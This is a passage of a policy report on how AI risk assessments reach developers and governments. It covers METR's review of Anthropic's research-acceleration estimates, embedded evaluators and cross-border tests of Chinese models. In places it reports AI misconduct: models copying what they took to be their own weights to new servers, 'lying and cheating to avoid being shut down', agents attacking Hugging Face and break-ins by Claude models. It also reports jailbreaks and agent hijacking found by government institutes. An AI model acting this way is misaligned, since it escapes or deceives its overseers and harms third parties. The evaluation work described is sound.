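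All three acted mainly on tests they had run or commissioned, and none said it had proof that its model had crossed the threshold. The most likely reason for the agreement is that their models reached similar capabilities at about the same time. Each company could also read the others' announcements, and after Anthropic acted, a rival that did nothing would have looked careless.

OpenAI did the same for hacking in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "high" capability in cybersecurity. Two months later, Anthropic announced Mythos and withheld it from the public.

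Other frameworks measure different things, so a declared threshold at one company may mean little at another. Meta's framework of February 2025 bases its threshold on whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a dangerous model could stay below it if attackers could get the same help elsewhere. xAI's framework of August 2025 includes a target of answering fewer than one in 20 harmful requests of certain kinds, which measures the safeguards more than the underlying danger. About a dozen developers had published frameworks at the end of 2025, and none were Chinese.

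Developers can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone. The cautious state in the earlier example reasons the same way when it races because its rival does. A weaker framework is therefore poor evidence that a company has lowered its risk estimate.

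### An argument about the number two

The best-documented dispute between a developer and an outside assessor concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research. If AI improves AI fast enough, people may lose control of it. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's threshold requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI be a plausible cause.

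In a risk report dated February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR still accepted the conclusion, because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do such research and nobody had publicly reported that it had. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The review therefore improved the reasons for the estimate without changing the estimate itself.

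In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". According to Brinsa, Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

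METR published its own estimate at the same time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Taken at face value, that range means the true figure is roughly as likely to be above two as below it. METR's baseline may also differ from the one in Anthropic's threshold. Whether Anthropic has reached its threshold is therefore a judgement that the company itself makes.

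Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it. Companies tend to be pessimistic in such filings, since shareholders can sue them for playing down risks. But on 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, wrote to a committee of British MPs that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

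Anthropic's stated position moved from "not yet" in August to broad agreement with "around twice" in December. This is about the closest example in the public record of a developer moving towards an outsider's estimate. The cause is uncertain, because the models kept improving during those months and Anthropic had privately thought the higher figure plausible all along. The estimate is also about the speed of research, so Anthropic could accept it without thinking a catastrophe any more likely, although Amodei's call for a slowdown suggests that he, at least, connects the two.

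### What changed after outside tests

Government institutes have led developers to change their safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI said CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could have taken over the computer it was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports of ways to get around its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering changes.

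Anthropic published a similar account that month. The two institutes had found several ways past the filters that protect Claude, including a universal jailbreak (a single method that works for many harmful requests). Anthropic then redesigned part of the system, because a patch would not have been enough.

Both accounts come from the companies, which had an interest in looking responsive, but they are specific enough to show that a government test can lead directly to a change. However, the institutes found a vulnerability in a safeguard, which a company can fix in a day without reconsidering how likely a catastrophe is.

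Private assessors have influenced test methods too. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them to be as dangerous as it could make them, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside assessors reviewed the procedure over several weeks and the company changed it in response. OpenAI also recorded which suggestions it adopted and why it rejected the others.

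Cases in which an institute's finding stopped or delayed a release are harder to find, though the institutes have had the opportunity to influence releases. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with outside testers, including the American and British institutes, and that testers had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates. A developer may have quietly postponed a model after bad results, but the Belfer Center's study of outside evaluations suggests that visible consequences of any kind are rare.

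### The embedded assessors

In late 2026 two companies began letting outside assessors work inside their offices, under pressure from an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also be dangerous long before release, while only the company's staff are using it.

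On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started getting employee-like access. Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk team. IT之家's Chinese news report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) states that Anthropic doesn't pay METR, and that METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees but takes money from government bodies such as UK AISI.

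OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, checking OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers and will publish some of what it learns.

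The table gives the publication terms for three of the arrangements. The terms for METR at Anthropic come from a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Apollo's come from a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it may publish | What the company can withhold |
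|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Its risk assessments, which Anthropic can't veto, and its opinion on whether any redactions were justified | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Two reports, including an account of what it couldn't assess | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
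| Transluce at OpenAI | A report on released models, including which requests for access OpenAI refused | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on models used only inside the company |

These terms are an improvement on those of a year earlier, when OpenAI's contracts required outside testers to get its written approval before publishing anything. But Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers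 worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The ban on publishing results about internal models matters most. If Apollo is right that some of the worst dangers arise before release, the ban withholds the results the public most needs. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, but governments may not see them.

According to METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the assessors state their main conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from that report. The October agreement limits redactions to set categories, so later reports may reveal more, although those categories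 still include details of model architecture.

Redaction doesn't always weaken a report this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence about dangerous behaviour may be easier to publish than evidence about a company's rate of progress, which its competitors would want.

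Liam Byrne, who chairs the British committee that White wrote to, had asked about the redactions in the November report. White refused to supply the full report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Outsiders can still learn a lot from METR's verdict if they trust METR, but they have very little they can check for themselves. This is true even in Britain, where the government partly funds METR and the safety institute works closely with Anthropic.

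### Do developers have anything to learn?

Developers may have little to learn from panels because they know their own models better than anyone else. The Report's main evidence on biological weapons came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could hardly have surprised either company. Companies based the thresholds they declared in 2025 mainly on their own tests. When METR saw Anthropic's private evidence, it agreed with the company that the risk was low.

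Developers know the most about their own models, but they don't always know enough. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't know about weaknesses in their safeguards until the institutes found them. Anthropic miscounted the results of a survey in a report about catastrophic risk. Сизов noted in October that reports of AI agents acting outside their instructions had appeared every week or two since late August. Outsiders who test the systems directly can do much more about these problems than panels that summarise published research.

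Commercial interest might instead decide which evidence a company acts on. In his September essay, Amodei warns that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom (opening reproduced in Mark, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). Developers fixed the security flaws quickly, but such flaws are easy to fix and embarrassing to leave. A finding that its research had doubled in speed would have been awkward for Anthropic, and the public report expressed more confidence than the private one that the company was still below its threshold. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to assure investors that safety problems wouldn't get in the way.

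That explanation also doesn't fit some of the facts well. Anthropic gave METR the private report that exposed the difference, and it gave up sales by restricting Mythos. A company that cared only about sales would probably have done neither. Candour could be self-interested too, since a reputation for it may help a company sell AI to banks and governments. But if both secrecy and openness count as self-interest, the explanation can't be tested against what the company discloses.

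Both accounts can be true, because a developer can learn from outsiders where its tests are weak and still be slow to accept a finding that would cost it money. Outside assessors are therefore most useful when they can publish an unwelcome conclusion with enough evidence for others to judge it. So far METR has been able to publish such a conclusion but not most of the evidence for it. Apollo's and Transluce's reports, due in 2027, will show whether OpenAI lets them publish more of the evidence, and whether it changes a release or a safeguard in response to unwelcome findings.

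## The dispute over how AI risk is framed

Assessors have to decide which risk their evidence concerns, even when they can publish all of it. A test in which a model breaks into a network could go into a report on cybercrime, AI escaping human control, or the power of the company that built the model. Governments and campaigners disagree sharply about that choice, and some object more to the subject of catastrophic risk than to any particular finding.

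### The competing framings

Officials in the Trump administration treat fear of AI as itself a danger. In *Remarks*, Vance (2025) told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and that such conferences were often "too risk averse". He argued that restricting AI now would protect established companies and paralyse a promising technology. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute welcomed the speech as a defence of "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try new things without first asking a regulator.

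A year later in Delhi, Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, compared AI with nuclear power, whose promise he said had gone unrealised for decades. He argued that a focus on "speculative risks" leads to centralised control and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He "totally" rejected global governance of AI, but said that laws protecting the public were necessary to earn its trust and that each country should write its own.

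American diplomats made the same case at the UN. The United States spoke against the UN's plans at a Security Council debate in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. WTOP reported that before the vote on the UN Panel in February 2026, the US counsellor Lauren Lovelace said AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". These objections mostly concern who should govern AI and how. A government could hold them and still think a catastrophe quite likely, though calling the risk speculative would then be odd.

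Many developing countries approach AI first as a question of unequal access. The Group of 77 (2026), the bloc of 134 developing countries, calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue". In its Geneva statement, the group proposed judging the UN's efforts by whether more of these countries gain knowledge, infrastructure, money and technology. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) uses almost the same words, and warns that countries may come to depend on foreign AI trained on their own data. In another statement, the Group of 77 said that discussions of oversight "can only be meaningful" alongside efforts to close these gaps. More evidence of danger is therefore unlikely to win the bloc's support for controls unless they come with help to close the gaps.

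The US and the Group of 77 both give AI's economic uses priority over catastrophic risk, but they propose very different policies. Kratsios offered American chips and models, with loans to buy them and volunteers to help install them. The Group of 77 wants technology transfer and a central role for the UN. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership", which uses Vance's preferred word, "opportunity".

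Other critics want to prioritise the harms of existing AI, such as discrimination, worker exploitation and the power of a few companies. In a joint statement published by CIPESA (2026), civil society groups from developing countries call the industry neocolonial and say that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that warnings of extinction are free advertising because they make the product sound immensely powerful.

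Many of these critics also say that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges each step of this argument. In one version, talk of catastrophe increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. The paper responds that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and may also have caused the talk of catastrophe. It adds that even if the talk did increase investment, attention to present harms wouldn't necessarily fall.

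In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as fast as companies, hospitals and regulators can absorb it. They give less weight to what a model can do in a laboratory than to who is using it and for what. They expect there to be time to adapt, and think governments should mainly make society more resilient. A sudden jump in test scores, which might alarm other experts, would not by itself change their forecast much.

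Chinese policy pairs development with *anquan*, a word that covers both "safety" and "security". China's 2023 rules on generative AI commit the state to giving development and *anquan* equal weight. *Anquan* can concern a model that behaves unpredictably, hacking, or chatbot answers that the Communist Party considers a threat to its rule. A British official and a Chinese one could therefore sign the same sentence about AI safety with different dangers in mind. Abroad, China stresses development. Its ambassador's speech in Geneva was about closing gaps between countries, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026).

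### How a framing changes the evidence

Bengio's answer to such disputes is to separate facts from preferences. He told reporters in July 2026 that when the two mix, "the truth gets distorted", and gave the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries as an example (United Nations transcript). That is a good reason for a panel to avoid recommending policies, but its members still have to choose which facts to collect, and their choice depends partly on what they think matters.

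The choice of framing begins with how "loss of control" is defined. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes both people passively handing decisions over to AI and an AI actively undermining their control. Bengio and colleagues (2026) cover only the active kind in their main discussion of loss of control, and address some forms of over-reliance in a separate chapter. The same expert could consistently put the risk at 30% under the broad definition and 3% under the narrow one.

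People who frame AI risk differently also apply different standards of proof. Kratsios contrasts speculative risks with "concrete opportunities", although many of the promised benefits are forecasts too. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, argues that uncertainty calls for precaution when the stakes are this high. A 10% chance of catastrophe doesn't meet a more-likely-than-not standard, but it may easily justify precautions given the size of the harm. Two officials can therefore agree on the 10% and still disagree about whether anyone has proved the case for precautions.

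At the same briefing, the UN Panel's co-chair Maria Ressa said the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, so the published text was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That doesn't quite follow, because a claim that loss of control is far-fetched would also have been contested and hard to include. The text is what members with different views could accept, and some of them may be less worried than it suggests.

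The framing also affects who counts as an expert. If the main question is whether an AI could escape, computer scientists seem the obvious people to ask. The UN Panel has a wider brief and also includes doctors, economists and a philosopher. Salvaggio complains that its report nearly ignores data labelers and content moderators, who would be important witnesses in an inquiry into how companies treat workers. Kratsios prefers rules for each sector, which would give more say to bodies such as medical and transport regulators.

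Finally, whoever writes a summary must choose what to put first, and these four readers of the UN Panel's Preliminary Report each emphasized something different.

| Reader | What the reader stressed |
|---|---|
| Rudaw, a Kurdish news network | There is no scientific guarantee that AI will stay under human control |
| Group of 77 | Computing power, data and expertise are highly concentrated |
| Fudan University | The potential benefits are significant |
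| Salvaggio | Decisions about design and deployment are the main drivers of harm |

All four points are in the Preliminary Report.

### One laboratory finding in two framings

The 2026 edition of the Report, for example, describes a laboratory study in which researchers presented some code and weights (trained parameters) to a model as its own, and the model copied them to new servers when it had the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues add that current models can't reliably complete the other steps needed to spread on their own, such as passing identity checks to rent computing power.

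Two advisers could describe the same experiment to a minister differently. One who worries about loss of control could say that an AI model has already copied what it took to be itself to another machine, and that models are getting better at the skills needed to keep running there. One who worries about corporate responsibility could say that a company's product moved some files after researchers gave it the files and the means to move them, and might add that the product still couldn't have rented a server.

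Both advisers have told the truth, but each has left something out. The first doesn't mention how much the researchers arranged, and the second gives the minister no reason to wonder what a more capable model would do with the same opportunity. The first account suggests preparing for AI systems that nobody can stop, while the second suggests holding companies responsible for how they train and release their products. The two policies are compatible, so ministers could agree on rules for developers while disagreeing about what the experiment means.

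The UN Panel's report describes models "lying and cheating to avoid being shut down", and a dispute over this framing followed. Ressa told reporters that this had happened in laboratory settings, but the opening paragraph of Rudaw's story doesn't mention the laboratory. Salvaggio argues that developers gave the models instructions that didn't rule out lying as a way to reach a goal, and disputes that the models learned to lie.

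That objection is partly about facts, so evidence can help. If prompts fully explained the behaviour, it should disappear when nobody invites it. The break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic reported over the summer make that explanation harder to believe. Salvaggio could still reasonably blame the company's training methods and weak barriers.

### The objection to Bengio's double role

Bengio chairs the Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. He also campaigns for governments to take extreme risks from AI more seriously, and his essay on arguments against AI safety says that governments are "still not taking them seriously enough". He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that researches safer ways to build AI. A sceptical government could reasonably question whether either body would ever have concluded that there was little to worry about.

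Tucker and colleagues make a careful version of this objection to the UN Panel, noting that the emphasis on catastrophic risk matches the research agendas of some prominent members. They don't doubt anyone's integrity. Without published methods, though, readers can't tell whether the emphasis came from the evidence or from who served on the Panel.

Salvaggio goes further and sees Bengio's outlook in the panel's definition of AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". The 2019 definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, referred to "human-defined objectives", whereas the panel's mentions neither humans nor objectives. But Salvaggio's own comparison shows that the OECD had dropped "human-defined" by November 2023, more than two years before the panel first met, so Bengio's influence can't explain that change.

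Bengio's defenders argue, first, that he doesn't write these documents alone. The Report's writers "jointly had full discretion" over the 2026 edition, and sceptics such as Kapoor and Narayanan took part. According to a disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent even the Chair's views, although Bengio, as Chair, still has the final say.

The second reply is that the Report records disagreement. Its 2026 edition explains that sceptics find an extreme loss of control implausible because AI may never develop the necessary abilities, or monitoring may catch dangerous behaviour in time. It cites six works for the view that human extinction is plausible and four for the opposite view. This is a good answer for the Report but not for the UN Panel, whose text has no similar account of the disagreement.

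The UN Panel has a co-chair from another field, the journalist Ressa. In July she put control third among her headlines, after the speed of progress and the concentration of power. Her presence may reassure people who think computer scientists have too much influence. But it may also make the panel look worse to officials in Washington, because her career has been about disinformation and Vance had used the Paris summit to attack European rules against "so-called misinformation".

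Bengio sometimes speaks as a researcher rather than as the Report's chair, as he does in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* when discussing the prospects for an international agreement. At the UN briefing, he separated the two roles less clearly. He said he was agnostic about how soon AI might start to improve itself, and that some researchers expected a plateau, but added that "my role is to raise a warning". A listener could easily have taken that for the panel's position.

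Giving a prominent sceptic equal control over the chapter on loss of control would be more useful than choosing a different kind of chair. Excluding everyone with a strong opinion about AI risk would leave few qualified candidates, and a chair known for dismissing the danger would raise the same problem in reverse. With a sceptic sharing control, governments would have better reason to trust the chapter if it came out much the same, and would learn that the choice of chair mattered if it changed a lot.

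### Experiments on framing

The largest study on the subject tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits, and then compared their concerns.

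Participants worried much more about immediate risks than existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. This counts against the distraction argument, at least for individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the finding leaves open whether institutions behave the same way. A person can worry about both at once, but a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings and a research agency has a fixed budget.

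Sceptics can also use this result. These headlines raised people's concern even though a headline contains very little evidence, so some of the concern that follows a panel's report may come from its framing rather than its findings. An experiment could separate the two by giving different groups the same findings in different orders.

A second set of experiments tried to make AI policy risks more vivid. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants worked with an AI system to write a story about how a possible future would affect their own lives. These stories made distant risks feel closer, but each experiment compared them with only one ready-made story, and the researchers did not track attitudes over time. They also warn that a personal story can draw attention away from the political problem, since earlier research found that accounts of individual cases may not change people's attitudes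 to systems.

Neither project tested government officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* surveyed officials in 2022 and 2023 but did not vary how the risk was described. No published experiment appears to have tested whether framing changes how far national officials are persuaded. Researchers could run one fairly cheaply by sending randomly chosen officials different summaries of the same panel report and then asking for their risk estimates.

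The summits are the closest thing to a test of how framing affects governments. The first two, at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, were about safety. Paris was an "action" summit and Delhi an "impact" summit. The Delhi hosts wanted to shift the conversation towards "demonstrable impact", according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. The United States refused to join the Paris statement, but it joined 91 countries and international organisations in signing the Delhi Declaration, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. China also signed the Delhi Declaration.

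The new framing may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. The Paris summit had already dropped "safety" from its title, and the United States still didn't sign its declaration. In Delhi, Kratsios welcomed the name changes but doubted they were much more than cosmetic. The text of the Delhi declaration or relations with India may have mattered more. And signing a declaration that is no longer mainly about danger doesn't show that a government takes danger more seriously.

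### From "safety" to "security"

Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, and the Network later did the same. One argument for using "security" is that it keeps sceptical governments interested in testing. Kratsios's speech in Delhi supports this a little. He warned that people were expanding control "in the name of safety", but he praised the security of American AI and announced an initiative on standards for secure AI agents.

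It is harder to show that the change in wording won any new support. The American institute had already tested models with Britain in 2024 under its old name, and alarm about Mythos explains the agreements of May 2026 better than a change in wording a year earlier. Governments also still accept "safety" in some contexts. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 2026 the leaders of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies that includes the United States, called for "safety-by-design" to protect children online. The administration seems to object to "safety" mainly when it sounds like a reason to slow AI down.

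The evidence is clearer that the range of risks being considered narrowed, though it narrowed differently in each country. When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept testing whether models could act on their own, so the change mostly affected work on present harms. In the United States, the tests in Trump's June order cover only hacking.

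Security usually implies an enemy, such as a hacker or a hostile state, and a model that escapes its developer's control doesn't fit that description well. The White House Accord avoided this problem by treating such a model as an intruder in someone else's computer system. This approach leaves out the slower ways people might lose control, such as coming to depend on systems they no longer understand.

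Calling a danger a security matter also makes governments more likely to keep the evidence secret, as with the classified tests in Trump's order. The label may be the only way to get some officials to take test results seriously, but secrecy prevents other governments from checking those results.

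## How rival states treat each other's evaluation results

CAISI keeps most of its tests of American models private but publishes tests of Chinese ones. Those reports and the Chinese responses are the best public evidence of whether one rival's test results can persuade the other.

A government or company that dislikes a result can reject the data, for example by saying the testers rigged the test. It can accept the data but dispute the conclusion, or quietly accept both and change the product. A changed product is the best sign that a result persuaded someone, but it is easy to miss because few companies will credit a rival government with finding their mistakes.

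### DeepSeek and "American AI dominates"

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with universities and other federal agencies. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump had told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models.

The most worrying results concerned security. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents running leading American models to be hijacked, that is, to follow an attacker's instructions instead of doing the task their user gave them. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

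Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In the test, DeepSeek's models were worse at hacking and software engineering, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. This weakness makes them less useful to an attacker. They were also easier to hijack and misuse, which makes them riskier to use. "American AI dominates" describes only the difference in skill. An official in Beijing could easily take the announcement for a sales pitch and ignore the hijacking result, which matters most to DeepSeek's users.

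Chinese readers could also object to what CAISI tested and when it published. The comparison left out V3.2, DeepSeek's newest model, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025). Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, reports that CAISI had tested an earlier DeepSeek model within a week of its release but didn't publish the results for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do. Politicians can therefore choose when a result comes out, even if they have no say in the testing.

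In Washington, the test strengthened existing suspicions. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* quotes Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, who hoped the test would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. A consultant called Chinese models "Huawei on steroids", after the Chinese telecoms company whose equipment American networks have had to remove. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek from all federal civilian agencies' computer systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The test may have had little to do with that decision, which came more than a year later, after American agencies had accused DeepSeek of copying American models.

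China's foreign ministry doesn't appear to have replied to the test.

### Milder reports on later models

CAISI's next reports had neutral titles and quoted no ministers. In December 2025, CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though still behind the best American ones. Kimi scored 40% on one set of hacking challenges, no better than DeepSeek V3.1 and far below GPT-5's 73.5%. But CAISI also reported that Kimi scored 93.1% in maths, higher than any American model in the comparison.

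The May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro included more results favorable to the Chinese side. CAISI (2026) found that V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It still estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models overall, whereas DeepSeek's figures implied a gap of about two months.

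DeepSeek couldn't fully check that estimate because two of the nine benchmarks were not public. Both were among the tests on which V4 did badly. Keeping the questions secret prevents developers from training models on them in advance, but it also requires DeepSeek to trust an agency of a government that calls the company an adversary.

In July 2026, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models and let it help with hacking. But it seemed to resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

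Findings like these should make CAISI's criticisms more believable, because an institute that only wanted to make Chinese models look bad would have left out the low prices and the maths score.

The choice of what to publish is harder to defend. According to Just Security, CAISI released five reports on Chinese models between January 2025 and August 2026, but hardly any on American ones. Two of the five came out in July, even though officials had reportedly told CAISI in June to pause its public reports. Every number in the reports may be right, but readers who see only the faults in one country's models can't tell whether the other country's models share them.

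CAISI also left results on censorship and Communist Party talking points out of its latest reports. In an August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked why it had stopped publishing them. Chinese officials would probably regard those results as political, so omitting them might make the reports easier for Beijing to accept. But Khanna's complaint shows that CAISI would also lose support in Congress by omitting them.

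### Kimi K3 as a ranking and a warning

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it soon topped a public ranking of models for front-end coding (building the parts of websites that users see). Axios reported the news under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), which many experts thought exaggerated. David Sacks, who was advising the White House on technology, warned that the United States could lose the AI race. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes how the model's performance supported his argument for regulating AI lightly.

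A week after the release, the British and American institutes published a joint test of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, a public benchmark based on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. It measures how far a model gets towards using each flaw to take over a computer. They also used The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that UK AISI had used to test Mythos.

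| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that the model turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached in The Last Ones, on average | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The two best American models had done so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks, as UK AISI had concluded about Mythos. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

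The institutes had switched off the safeguards on the closed American models, as is common in such tests. The ranking is therefore a fair comparison of ability but a poor guide to how much help a criminal could get from each model. The public versions of the American models have their safeguards on, so a criminal might get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses.

Shen (2026) and Khanna both described the test accurately but drew different lessons from it. Shen's story in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, presented the test as a challenge to Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese AI. Khanna quoted the finding on safeguards and treated the test as a reason for more concern.

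### What weak elicitation does to each reading

The test may have understated what Kimi K3 can do. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro done shortly before, stated that its methods "likely slightly" underestimated open-weight models because the testers hadn't looked for techniques that would improve the models' performance. Moonshot had also not yet released Kimi K3's weights, and because of how the model was hosted, the institutes could run only some of their tests. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

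Critics also pointed out that Kimi K3 uses an unusually large number of tokens. It may have reached the limit of 100 million per attempt on the simulated network before it ran out of approaches to try.

Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* collects early opinions from outside testers, who disagreed about how good the model was. A private security benchmark put it at about the level of GPT-5.5, but one tester found it worse than xAI's Grok 4.5 on most of his company's security tests.

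If the institutes underestimated Kimi K3, the ranking exaggerates the American lead and the warning is too mild. A Chinese official would then have reason to call the ranking unfair, while a hospital that relied on it would have too little time to improve its defences. Better elicitation would partly answer the Chinese complaint but also make the model look more dangerous.

The exact success rate also matters more to the ranking than to the warning. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10% and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 22 times has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. If better elicitation raised the rate to 30%, seven attempts would give about the same chance. That change would matter a lot for the ranking, but a patient attacker could succeed at either rate. Real attackers might not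 get 22 attempts, though, since failed ones can alert defenders.

UK AISI planned to retest Kimi K3 on the same basis as the other open-weight models once Moonshot released its weights. Moonshot released them after the joint test, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

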